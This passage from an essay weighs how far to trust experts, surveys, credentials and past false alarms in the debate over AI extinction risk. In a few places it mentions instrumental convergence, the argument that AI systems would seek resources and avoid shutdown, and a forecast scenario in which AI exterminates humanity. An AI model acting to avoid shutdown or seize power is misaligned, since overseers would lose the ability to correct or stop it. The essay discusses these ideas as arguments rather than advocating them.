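This charge is a good reason to read a proposed rule carefully. An audit that applies only to companies spending enormous sums on training would spare the seven engineers, and a limit on the pace of frontier development would fall mainly on the companies that have called for one. But the charge is about who would benefit from a rule, not whether AI is dangerous. Untested drugs can kill people even if drug companies may gain when strict trials keep small rivals out of the market.

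People on both sides of the dispute have financial interests. Mathur points out that Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic who says AI terrifies him, could make billions when the company goes public. Tallinn says he invested out of fear, not for profit. Sacks comes from venture capital, where many firms stand to gain from light regulation. A reader who discounts Tallinn's views on regulation because of his financial interest should also discount the views of investors who oppose it.

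### Skeptics called paid, ignorant or in denial

People who warn about AI risk also question their opponents' financial motives. In his essay against the idea of a corporate plot, Alexander remarks in brackets that Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. LeCun does have a financial interest, and readers should allow for it. But he was dismissing fears of an AI takeover years before he founded that company, so the defence that Alexander offers for Amodei also helps LeCun, though less than it might, because he was working for Meta for most of that time. Pinker's doubts are harder to attribute to money, since he is a psychologist who published them in 2018 and has no AI company to protect.

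Skeptics also hear that they don't understand the subject. After Pinker's earlier debate, one reader on the warners' side suggested that he hadn't read about instrumental convergence, the argument that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Greenwood's imaginary drone researchers treat anyone who asks how the dogs will become intelligent as a technically illiterate fool.

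A charge of ignorance can be excellent evidence if the critic says what the speaker has missed and why it matters. Pinker's objection about alpha males does look weaker to someone who knows that argument, because the argument doesn't require machines to have any lust for power. But a skeptic may know the argument well and think it fails. A warner can find out whether the skeptic knows the argument by discussing it with him. A warner who calls the skeptic ignorant without doing so is only reporting that they disagree.

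The accusation of denial is harder to defend. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) uses a label familiar from the dispute over climate change. People who deny that the planet is warming reject a long series of measurements. Evidence that AI systems misbehave is growing, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes, and someone can accept all the evidence of misbehavior while doubting that it points to extinction.

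Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, as saying that people on the left deny that AI matters because a world-changing technology would undermine their picture of the tech industry as vapid and its people as thieves. This may be true of some of them. Duncan's portrait of people who warn about AI risk as a religious community similarly explains their beliefs by what those beliefs do for them. Anyone can invent such an explanation for an opponent, but it cannot show that the opponent is mistaken. It is useful only after someone has shown the mistake on other grounds and wants to know how the opponent came to make it.

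### Applying the same discounts to both sides

The table sorts the main grounds for dismissal. For each, it shows whether the discount would still seem fair if the speaker were on the other side, which is part of the working test for affiliation.

| Ground | Used against | Evidence or prejudice | What survives on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Amodei, Tallinn, LeCun, opponents of regulation | Evidence | Less weight for opinions that serve the interest |
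| Short tenure | Coxon | Mostly evidence, about one company | Caution about how that company makes decisions |
| Age | Coxon | Mostly prejudice | Almost nothing once his experience is known |
| Being male | Warners | Prejudice | Nothing |
| Lifestyle | Warners | Both | Caution about conflicts of interest and borrowed opinions |
| Membership of a movement | Effective altruists, rationalists | Both | Agreement among members counts for less |
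| Ignorance | Pinker, critics without technical training | Both | A specific argument the speaker has missed |
| Mistaken predictions | Pinker | Evidence | Less weight for similar predictions |
| Denial or a need to believe | Skeptics, warners | Mostly prejudice | Nothing until someone has shown the belief is false |

Trusting a claim less because the speaker has a financial interest in it is the most widely useful discount, but as with the discount for Ines's campaign, whether it applies depends on what the speaker says. It applies to LeCun when he says AI is safe and to Tallinn when he defends his investment. By this standard, Coxon's warning deserves more trust than the same warning from an executive who still holds shares.

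The discount for belonging to a group applies to skeptics too. Johnston's overlapping web of accounts is a reason to suspect that some skeptics are repeating one another, just as Amodei's 2013 discussion with Yudkowsky is a reason to suspect that some of those who warn about AI risk are doing the same.

Gebru's case needs a different remedy. Most of these discounts reduce the weight given to a speaker who already has an audience. They would have done little for her in 2023, when the complaint was that journalists rarely asked the women at all. Discounting Hinton on bias would have helped only if the journalists had then called someone who had studied it.

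## Credentials and prestige as evidence of reliability

A journalist who asks Hinton about biased hiring software because he has a Nobel Prize is treating the prize as a sign that he will be right. A prize, title or employer is evidence of reliability if the people who have it are right about the matter at hand more often than the people who lack it. Otherwise, a hearer who is impressed by it is only deferring to status.

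### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other on a subject he can't judge for himself. Goldman thinks the novice may have five kinds of evidence about them:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
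- what qualified people think of their expertise, including any credentials they have earned
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A credential is a kind of testimony. When a university awards a doctorate, its examiners vouch for the holder's competence in one field, so the credential is only as reliable as their judgment.

The other kinds of evidence have drawbacks too. A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but he may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence about who is right, but it may only show who has had more practice at debating. Counting experts can mislead the novice just as counting members of Priya's movement can, because a hundred people who believe whatever their guru says give him no more evidence than the guru alone.

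Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence novices can get, because they can often check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. For example, a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

### When a credential stops adding anything

Credentials matter most to a hearer who knows nothing else about the speaker. Suppose 80% of forecasters with a doctorate are skilled, compared with 40% of those without one. Skilled forecasters are right 90% of the time, and the rest are right half the time. The table shows how likely a forecaster's next prediction is to be right, before and after the hearer learns that nine of the forecaster's last ten predictions were right.

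| What the hearer knows | With a doctorate | Without a doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether she has a doctorate | 82% | 66% |
| Also that nine of her last ten predictions were right | 90% | 89% |

The doctorate makes a difference of 16 percentage points before the hearer learns her track record, and only about one afterwards. One piece of evidence screens off another if, once a person has the first, the second no longer affects what he should believe. Here the track record almost screens off the doctorate, because the doctorate was only a clue to her skill and the record is a better one. An argument can also screen off a credential if the hearer can check the argument. Once a computer has verified every step of a mathematical proof, the hearer has equal reason to believe it whether a professor or a teenager wrote it.

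Hearers can overestimate how much they have checked. Someone who follows every step of an argument that AI systems will seek power may still be taking its premises about machine learning on trust, and the author's training is relevant to whether those premises are reliable.

### The same paper under different names

Peer reviewers can check an argument more easily than most hearers, because they are specialists and have the whole paper in front of them. If they judged only the work, the author's name would make little difference.

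In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether an author's prominence affects peer review. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. Rejection was recommended by 23% of those who saw Smith's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

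Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points compared with the anonymous version, and Inoua's raised it by 17. The experiment can't show which reviewers were right about the paper. A reviewer may fairly trust a laureate on things the reviewer can't check, such as the care taken in the analysis. But that hardly justifies a 42-point gap between coauthors of the same paper. Rank may not explain the whole gap, because the two names also suggest different ethnic backgrounds.

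In *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (2017), Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin report an experiment on real decisions at a computer science conference that accepted about 16% of submissions. Four committee members reviewed each paper. Two worked single-blind, knowing the authors' names and affiliations, and two worked double-blind, without that information.

Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, by 1.58 for papers from top universities and by 2.10 for papers from top companies. A top company's paper with a 20% chance of a favourable recommendation from a blind reviewer would have about a 34% chance from one who saw the company's name. Both pairs of reviewers read the same papers, so the quality of the papers can't explain the difference, though famous authors may well write better ones.

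Reviewers who could see authors' names also volunteered to review 22% fewer papers and preferred those from top universities and companies, so an unknown author can be at a disadvantage before anyone has judged her work.

### What blinding loses

Double-blind review reduces this bias, but it also hides evidence about the author's reliability. A referee who doesn't know who the author is can't find out that she invented data for an earlier paper, or that the maker of the drug she is testing pays her salary, and reading the paper won't reveal either fact. Blinding is also imperfect, because referees can often guess an author from the topic, the references or a draft posted online. Famous authors are probably the easiest to guess.

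A journal can keep most of the benefit of anonymous review by hiding the names until the referees have written their reports, and then having an editor check for conflicts of interest and past misconduct. The referees have already judged the argument by then, so the names can't influence their judgment. A reader of an essay on AI risk can do much the same by looking up the author only after finishing it. They can then use what they learn to decide how far to trust the premises they couldn't check.

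### What a Turing Award certifies

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won their Turing Award for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks a central part of computing. The award is excellent evidence that they understand how such networks learn. But the danger of AI also depends on what future systems will try to do, whether people could stop them and how governments would react. The prize committee had no reason to assess how well the winners judge those things.

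Hinton's record shows that an expert can be right about what a technology will be able to do and wrong about its effects. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Writing for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has admitted his mistake about jobs. Neural networks did become good at reading scans, but he misjudged how this would affect the profession, and that judgment is closer to the kind that a prediction of catastrophe requires. Still, one bad forecast about jobs is only a modest reason to doubt him about extinction.

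The three laureates also disagree too much for the award to be a reliable guide. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of doom of 20% for Bengio, 10–20% for Hinton and less than 0.01% for LeCun. Bengio's figure is more than 2,000 times LeCun's. They may define "doom" differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. At least one of the estimates is probably far from what the evidence supports.

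Counting two laureates against one would not help much. LeCun once worked in Hinton's research group, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, so their opinions did not form independently. Since they share so much technical knowledge, their disagreement probably comes largely from judgments this knowledge doesn't settle.

Each side has at least one laureate, so the prizes are more useful for answering accusations of ignorance than for showing which side is right. Anyone who cites Hinton's prize as a reason to believe his conclusion has to explain why LeCun's doesn't count equally against it.

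Where someone works can be better evidence of their reliability than a prize if the job gives them access to relevant facts. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic jointly warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors. The company scientists are less famous than the laureates, but they can see how much research AI already does at their companies. That is a good reason to believe them about the present state of automation, even if their employers' interests call for some caution about their other claims.

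### What surveys of AI researchers measure

A hearer who can't choose among famous researchers might ask what thousands of less famous ones think. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that concern is common among specialists, but it doesn't show how many of them fear extinction, since some might want a slowdown for other reasons, such as job losses or misinformation.

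The research group AI Impacts asks researchers directly about extinction. Its 2024 survey covered 1,580 who had presented papers at major conferences. According to Alexander, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

In the same year, a team at University College London asked a different question and got very different results. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers, asking them to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. In another question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

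The same person could easily give both answers, even though the two surveys seem to conflict. A researcher may give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which he sees every day. So we can't conclude from the 3% figure that researchers dismiss the danger, or from the AI Impacts figure that they are preoccupied with it.

Critics also say that the AI Impacts survey encourages alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many skeptics did the same, the sample would lean towards worry. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings lead people to underrate its methods. The University College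 London survey could have a similar problem, since only about 5% of the researchers contacted completed it. People who think extinction is the only question worth asking may have ignored it.

More basically, researchers may not have settled opinions about the distant future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that different wordings of a question produce substantially different answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the typical researcher gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When researchers were asked nearly the same question, when every occupation would be fully automatable, the date they gave for an even chance was 2116, 69 years later.

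In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the London team values its respondents' answers for showing how the people closest to the technology see its risks, not as forecasts. That seems the right way to use both surveys. They are good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but we can't learn much from them about how great it is.

### Ignorance among the unworried, or self-selection among the worried

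Researchers who build AI may not have studied its dangers. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is one of the main arguments for expecting AI systems to seek power. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with ideas like this.

One explanation is that they haven't heard the arguments and would worry more if they had. Field favours something like this, and recommends that people who want to communicate about AI safety start by explaining the basic concepts clearly.

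The other explanation is self-selection. People who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, learn the vocabulary and take jobs in AI safety, so the pattern would appear even if the fear were baseless. Similarly, people who can cast a horoscope are probably more likely than astronomers to believe in astrology, but astronomers don't need to learn how to cast one to dismiss it.

The way Field found participants makes self-selection hard to rule out. About 90% of the 1,090 people Field contacted did not reply, and those who did may have had unusually strong opinions. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. But the safety researchers made up only 9% of respondents, and most came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, so they may have picked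 up their opinions from the same people who taught them the vocabulary.

The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about the practical side of machine learning. Although many of the researchers didn't know the standard arguments, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

If people are unworried about AI risk mainly because they don't know the arguments, they should become more worried when someone teaches them. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard by Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk after the talk and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered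 it.

This fits the first explanation, but newcomers are more easily swayed by bad arguments as well as good ones. There was no control group, and one of the best-known warners argued for the danger while the objections came mainly from a moderator. Before the talk, people who knew more were not significantly more worried than those who knew less. That might count against both explanations if the audience were typical, but these people had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and their median estimate was already 50% when they arrived. A fairer test would give randomly chosen researchers the best case on each side and ask them again a few months later.

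### Forecasting records as an alternative to rank

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this raised the question of what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock then collected tens of thousands of predictions from nearly 300 experts, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that those most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate than their obscure colleagues. He later helped identify "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good records of predicting world events, many of whom had no relevant credentials.

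In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, as did Todd. Company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd says that when they predicted something would happen in six months, a hearer should have expected it in six to 18.

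These results don't fit the usual ranking of who is reliable. Superforecasters have the best record on politics but did about as badly as the public on AI, so a track record, like a credential, may be good evidence only on the subject it was earned in. Company leaders have the most to gain from sounding optimistic, but their forecasts were fairly close, perhaps because they had seen models that outsiders hadn't.

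However, Todd's scores come from a single 18-month period in which AI progressed quickly. Most of the questions depended on that progress, so they are closer to one repeated test than to many independent ones. Someone who always predicts rapid progress would have scored well in this period but would score badly in a decade of stagnation.

Some people who warn about AI risk have erred in the opposite direction from Todd. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had helped write and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had revised this to about 75%, so a change they expected to take 12 months would take 16. Their forecast was too fast, but it was specific enough for anyone to check, and they published the result.

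### Why good capability forecasts may not carry over to catastrophe

A person could predict exactly what AI will be able to do and still be a poor judge of whether it will kill anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that optimists and pessimists alike thought faster progress would raise the risk because society would have less time to adapt. The experts' forecasts implied five times as much risk of a deadly global catastrophe in a rapid scenario as in a slow one. But forecasters disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill 10% of the world's population, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

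Forecasters also get much less practice at predicting catastrophes than at predicting AI capabilities. New test results appear every few months, so people who predict capabilities can learn from their mistakes. But suppose one forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next 75 years, with a constant risk each year, and another gives it practically no chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only about 3% more likely if the second forecaster was right, so those years would barely help anyone choose between the two forecasters.

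Capability forecasts do matter to someone whose view of the danger depends on them. AI progressed faster than almost everyone in Todd's comparison expected, so a skeptic who felt safe because he expected slow progress now has less reason to feel safe. The fast progress doesn't weaken the position of a skeptic who expected it but thinks people will be able to control very capable systems.

### Whether the messenger changes what the public believes

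The finance reviewers responded strongly to a famous name, but ordinary readers may care less about who is telling them about AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read either nothing or a short text about AI's effect on the environment. The text was favourable or unfavourable to AI, and came from a scientist or a journalist.

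Participants then rated AI's environmental impact on a scale from −100 to 100. Compared with people who had read nothing, those who read the favourable text gave ratings about 20 points higher when it came from a scientist and 21 points higher when it came from a journalist. The unfavourable text lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the study's many other outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

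Readers may still have considered the source, because the journalist was reporting what scientists had found and both versions therefore rested on scientists' word. People did adjust their beliefs in experiments by Collins and colleagues, which contrasted a nurse with a drug addict. Electricity use is also a more familiar subject than extinction, and readers who don't know what to make of a claim may rely more on who makes it.

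Even with a null result like this one, prestige could still matter earlier, when editors decide whom to quote. If readers respond mainly to what they are told, a laureate's fame may influence them mainly by making them more likely to see his claims, much as the conference reviewers preferred to read papers from famous institutions.

In *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang (2026) reports an experiment from April 2026 in which 635 Chinese adults saw a mock social media post about a risk from AI and rated how credible it was. The post was attributed to scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a science influencer or an AI system. Such ratings can show whom people trust, but to learn whether people trust the right sources, researchers would also need to know how often each kind of source is right about AI's risks.

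## Whether past false alarms justify discounting AI warnings

Nobody can yet check how often warnings of an AI catastrophe are right, but people have predicted many other catastrophes. Some skeptics think the poor record of those predictions is reason enough to give the AI warnings little credence. This discount applies to anyone who warns of catastrophe, regardless of their employer, prizes or friends.

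### The argument from failed prophecies

Pinker makes the argument in an essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*. He traces warnings of an imminent doomsday from the Hebrew prophets to men with sandwich boards on the sidewalk, and argues that scientists give such warnings too. His main example is the Y2K bug. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Experts warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read the year as 1900 and fail, causing planes to fall from the sky and nuclear power plants to melt down. The world spent $100 billion on preparations, and almost nothing happened. Pinker thinks annihilation by AI is a threat of the same kind.

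Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau as saying in 1979 that a third world war was coming and nothing could prevent it.

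Failed predictions are easy to cherry-pick, so the argument from past false alarms is stronger if something explains why people would keep predicting doom even when none was coming. Ben Landau-Taylor suggests an explanation in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), a history of such predictions since the First World War. In his account, intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, such as radioactive dust covering the whole planet. Some of them then make looser assumptions and describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat these scenarios without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, usually though no one has refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake always lies in the leap from "possible in principle" to "soon".

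If he is right, people would predict doom about as often in a safe world as in a dangerous one. Under the odds rule, a new prediction would multiply the odds of doom by a factor close to 1. This is the strongest form of the argument, and it doesn't assume that the people who warn about AI are fools or liars.

Some skeptics see a closer parallel with religious prophecy, since predictions about superintelligence also involve a sudden break in history that ends in destruction or paradise. Landau-Taylor finds the resemblance loose because Christian movements expected Christ, not technology, to transform the world. The resemblance may explain why some people find the prediction attractive, but it can't show that the prediction is false. Climate scientists also predict disasters, and they have earned trust because their earlier projections of warming mostly came true. A hearer can fairly ask people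 who warn about AI for something similar, such as predictions about the next few years that would fail if their theory were wrong.

### How much depends on the reference class

Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if *s* out of *n* similar predictions came true, the chance that the next one will is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). In an invented example, one hearer compares an AI warning with 50 prophecies of the end of the world, all of them wrong, and calculates a 1 in 52 chance that the warning is right, or about 2%. Another hearer compares the same warning with 50 warnings from specialists about technical hazards, 10 of which were right, and gets 11 in 52, or about 21%. Both use the same rule, but their answers differ by a factor of 11 because they compare the warning with different records.

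The first answer also depends on how many prophets the hearer counts. If he adds 950 failed prophecies by street preachers, the answer drops to about 0.1%, although he has learned nothing about AI. Laplace's rule treats the predictions as repeated trials of the same thing, but a preacher's prediction and a computer scientist's are different things. The rule also assumes that the chance of a prediction coming true never changes, whereas Landau-Taylor accepts that technology has become more destructive since 1918.

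Some comparisons depend mainly on tone. A writer for the newsletter Pessimists Archive likens Yudkowsky to Ehrlich because both are fatalists. Yudkowsky once said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. But gloomy people are sometimes right, as the physicist Leo Szilard was when he worried about atomic bombs years before anyone had built one. Tone is a good basis for a reference class only if gloomy forecasters are wrong more often than equally informed cheerful ones.

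It can also be hard to tell which warnings failed. Landau-Taylor includes nuclear war and global warming in his list, but neither danger is over. Other predicted harms may not have happened because people heeded the warnings. He notes that rich countries cleaned up their air and rivers by requiring industry to treat its waste. People sometimes defend the Y2K warnings this way, but Pinker has a good answer, which is that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either.

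Other warnings were right about the harm but wrong about its importance. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 argues that many people who feared new technologies correctly foresaw what would be lost, though the gains turned out to be larger. Machines did put textile workers out of work. That is some comfort about most technologies, but no gain could make up for human extinction.

The closest thing to a real count suggests that people are too quick to call warnings false alarms. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four clear cases, according to PreventionWeb. If the other 84 were counted as correct warnings, Laplace's rule would give a 94% chance that the next warning is correct, but that would misuse the study, because a case that isn't a clear false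 alarm may be unsettled. As The Nature Institute explains, the sample also consisted of cases in which someone had claimed there was no real risk, so it can't show how often warnings in general come true. The study also looked for needless regulation, and governments seldom regulate because of one person's warning.

### Learning from warners who were right

In *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and Eddy, two former American national security officials, study people who correctly foresaw disasters. They call them Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. In an article based on the book, they give the example of the engineers who warned about the O-ring seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Clarke and Eddy ask whether Yudkowsky is a modern Cassandra, but leave the question open.

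The book offers a checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", for deciding which lone warners deserve attention. It covers the warning, the decision makers, the warner and the critics. Signs that a warning deserves attention include a warner who is a proven technical expert and relies on data, and officials who each think the problem is someone else's job. The checklist also covers common reasons people ignore a warning, such as its sounding outlandish or having no precedent.

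*Book review* (2018), by a professional investor, tests the checklist on the warnings about Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous financial fraud. The warner scored high, but the warning and the critics scored low, and the reviewer concluded that the book's advice would have made the case a fairly low priority. The reviewer then tried other warnings, including the joke campaign against "dihydrogen monoxide" (water), and kept getting the answer "maybe".

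A bigger problem is that the checklist comes mainly from warnings that proved right. The reviewer ignores most of the thousands of people who warn that some company is in trouble, because the correct warnings look too much like the mistaken ones. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 lone warners are right. Nine of those 10 might fit the checklist, but so might 297 (30%) of the 990 who are wrong. Only 9 of the 306 who fit, or about 3%, would then be right. Someone who studied only the 10 who were right would think the checklist worked very well, because 9 of them fit it.

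Lists of warnings that proved right therefore have the same fault as lists of failed predictions. *Warnings* is more useful for identifying bad reasons to ignore people. A claim that sounds outlandish may still be true, but sounding outlandish isn't evidence for it.

### Why nobody could record a correct warning of extinction

Every past prediction of human extinction was wrong, but anyone alive to check would find this however dangerous the world had been. If humanity had died out before 2000, nobody would be left to credit Russell with being right. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes a similar caveat about the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users can safely predict that humanity will survive because "points won't matter if everybody dies".

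This selection problem weakens the inference from the record of failed extinction prophecies. Russell gave humanity a 25% chance of surviving the century. Suppose an optimist gave it 90%. Ordinarily, survival would multiply the odds favouring the optimist over Russell by 3.6. But a hearer might reply that he was bound to find himself alive whichever forecast was right, so his survival favours neither. Philosophers disagree about this, since he might not have been alive to ask. Even if survival does count, a factor of 3.6 is only modest evidence for the optimist.

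The problem doesn't affect predictions of disasters that would leave survivors. If famine had killed hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s, the rest of the world would have remembered that Ehrlich was right. Survivors could also have recorded a Y2K disaster, or the destruction of European civilisation that the British statesman Stanley Baldwin predicted in 1932. We can often explain why these warnings failed. Pinker explains, for instance, that farming improved and people had fewer children as they escaped poverty. If someone who warns about AI makes the same kind of mistake as Ehrlich, such as assuming that people won't adapt, a hearer may hold it against the argument.

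Mueller complains instead that people who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade will be able to boast afterwards that they were "90 percent right". Survival could not refute such a forecast, but many forecasts of this kind can be tested together if they concern disasters that would leave survivors. If 50 independent disasters each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance that none would happen would be about 0.5%. A long run of such warnings without a disaster would therefore be good evidence that the forecasters had exaggerated the risks.

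In his November 2026 essay, Pinker points out that 2027, which *AI 2027* had called the most likely year, was about six weeks away. It was the most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever people can), and the median estimates behind the forecast ranged from 2028 to 2032. *AI 2027* sets the extermination of humanity in 2030. If no such AI arrives in 2027, that will count slightly against the forecast, but it won't be another failed prediction of doom.

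### How far specific evidence should move the starting point

LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. In 2024 Alexander answered this kind of argument, which he called the "coffeepocalypse". He pointed out that some past fears came true, and that people worried too little about other dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. A list of false alarms supports a general rule only if false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubted that anyone had shown this. He added that coffee is a poor example, because rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did use them to organise the French Revolution.

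Alexander admitted that his own side makes similar arguments. One of its favourite stories is that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, which few people doubted.

The skeptics' best answer is that they don't mean the coffee example as a proof. They think a hearer should start from a base rate, and that people who warn about AI then have to give him specific evidence to change his estimate. The table shows how this works for the two hearers who used Laplace's rule.

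| What the specific evidence does to the odds | Hearer who starts at 2% | Hearer who starts at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Divides them by 3 | 0.6% | 8% |
| Multiplies them by 3 | 6% | 45% |
| Multiplies them by 10 | 16% | 73% |
| Multiplies them by 100 | 66% | 96% |

The starting point matters a lot when the evidence is weak and much less when it is strong, so the two hearers can't settle their disagreement without discussing the evidence about AI. Pinker does discuss it, arguing for example that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would not be foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. Alexander argues that nobody has a compelling reason to expect AI progress to stop just before it reaches human level. Either of them may be wrong, but we can't tell which from a list of failed prophecies.

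The *Challenger* disaster shows the danger of relying on the base rate alone. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, so Laplace's rule would have put the risk of disaster on the next flight at about 4%. But the engineers had specific evidence that cold made the rubber O-rings stiffer and less able to seal the joints, and the forecast was for the coldest launch yet. None of the 24 safe flights had launched in such cold weather, so they gave no reason to dismiss the engineers' evidence.

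### What the moral stakes add

If encroachers are right, moral stakes might affect what a hearer should believe about a warning. One stake is the speaker's interest in a fair hearing. A hearer who dismisses her as just another doomsayer overlooks that she may be an exception, and Moss objects to other uses of statistics for the same reason. Her complaint is weaker than Franklin's, because she chose to predict doom and the dismissal doesn't add to a long history of oppression. The wider pattern is more worrying, because if every hearer dismisses such warnings as a category, nobody can alert the public to an unprecedented disaster.

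People other than the speaker also have a stake in whether a true warning is believed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the *Challenger* disaster and argues that the bar for taking a warning seriously should be low when the possible harm is enormous. One objection is that probabilities of AI harm are guesswork. The paper replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

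Another objection is that this reasoning invites "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens something so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to be a reason to hand over your wallet. The paper's answer is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This won't convince skeptics who reject those claims, but even a hearer who knows only that 50 past prophecies failed is left with a 2% chance that this one is true. A 2% chance that everyone will die amounts to about 160 million expected deaths.

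False alarms can do great harm too. Pinker blames the 1960s nuclear arms race on fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and points out that uncertain fears about nuclear weapons served to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also worries about fatalism. In a 2013 survey in four countries, most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people had to focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. The UCL Warning Research Center's *Warnings Briefing Note* adds that false weather alarms can make people respond less to real danger, though authorities can also use them to teach people about risk.

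Some of these stakes favour believing the warning and others favour doubting it, so a hearer can't use them to decide whether to believe it. They help more when he decides what to do, because he can then weigh each proposed measure separately. A $100 billion programme that removed a 2% chance of disaster would be worth its price if the disaster would cost more than $5 trillion. A war is much harder to justify, because it kills people even if the alarm is false. The mistake over Iraq is a strong reason not to invade a country on weak evidence, but it gives little reason not to send inspectors.

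### When a discount becomes a refusal to listen

A hearer may use a base rate to decide how much time to give a warning. Nobody can study every prophecy, and if a stranger announces the end of the world without giving reasons, the hearer can rely on the base rate alone. If the speaker does give reasons, he should be able to explain why he compares her with one group of past warners and not another. He can also calculate the base rate for several groups. If he would support the same safety tests whether the rate is 2% or 21%, he doesn't need to decide which figure is better.

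A hearer should treat skeptics the same way, since people who said AI was about to stall have a record of failures too. As with claims that sound like science fiction, he shouldn't count the same doubt twice, once against the warning and again against the speaker.

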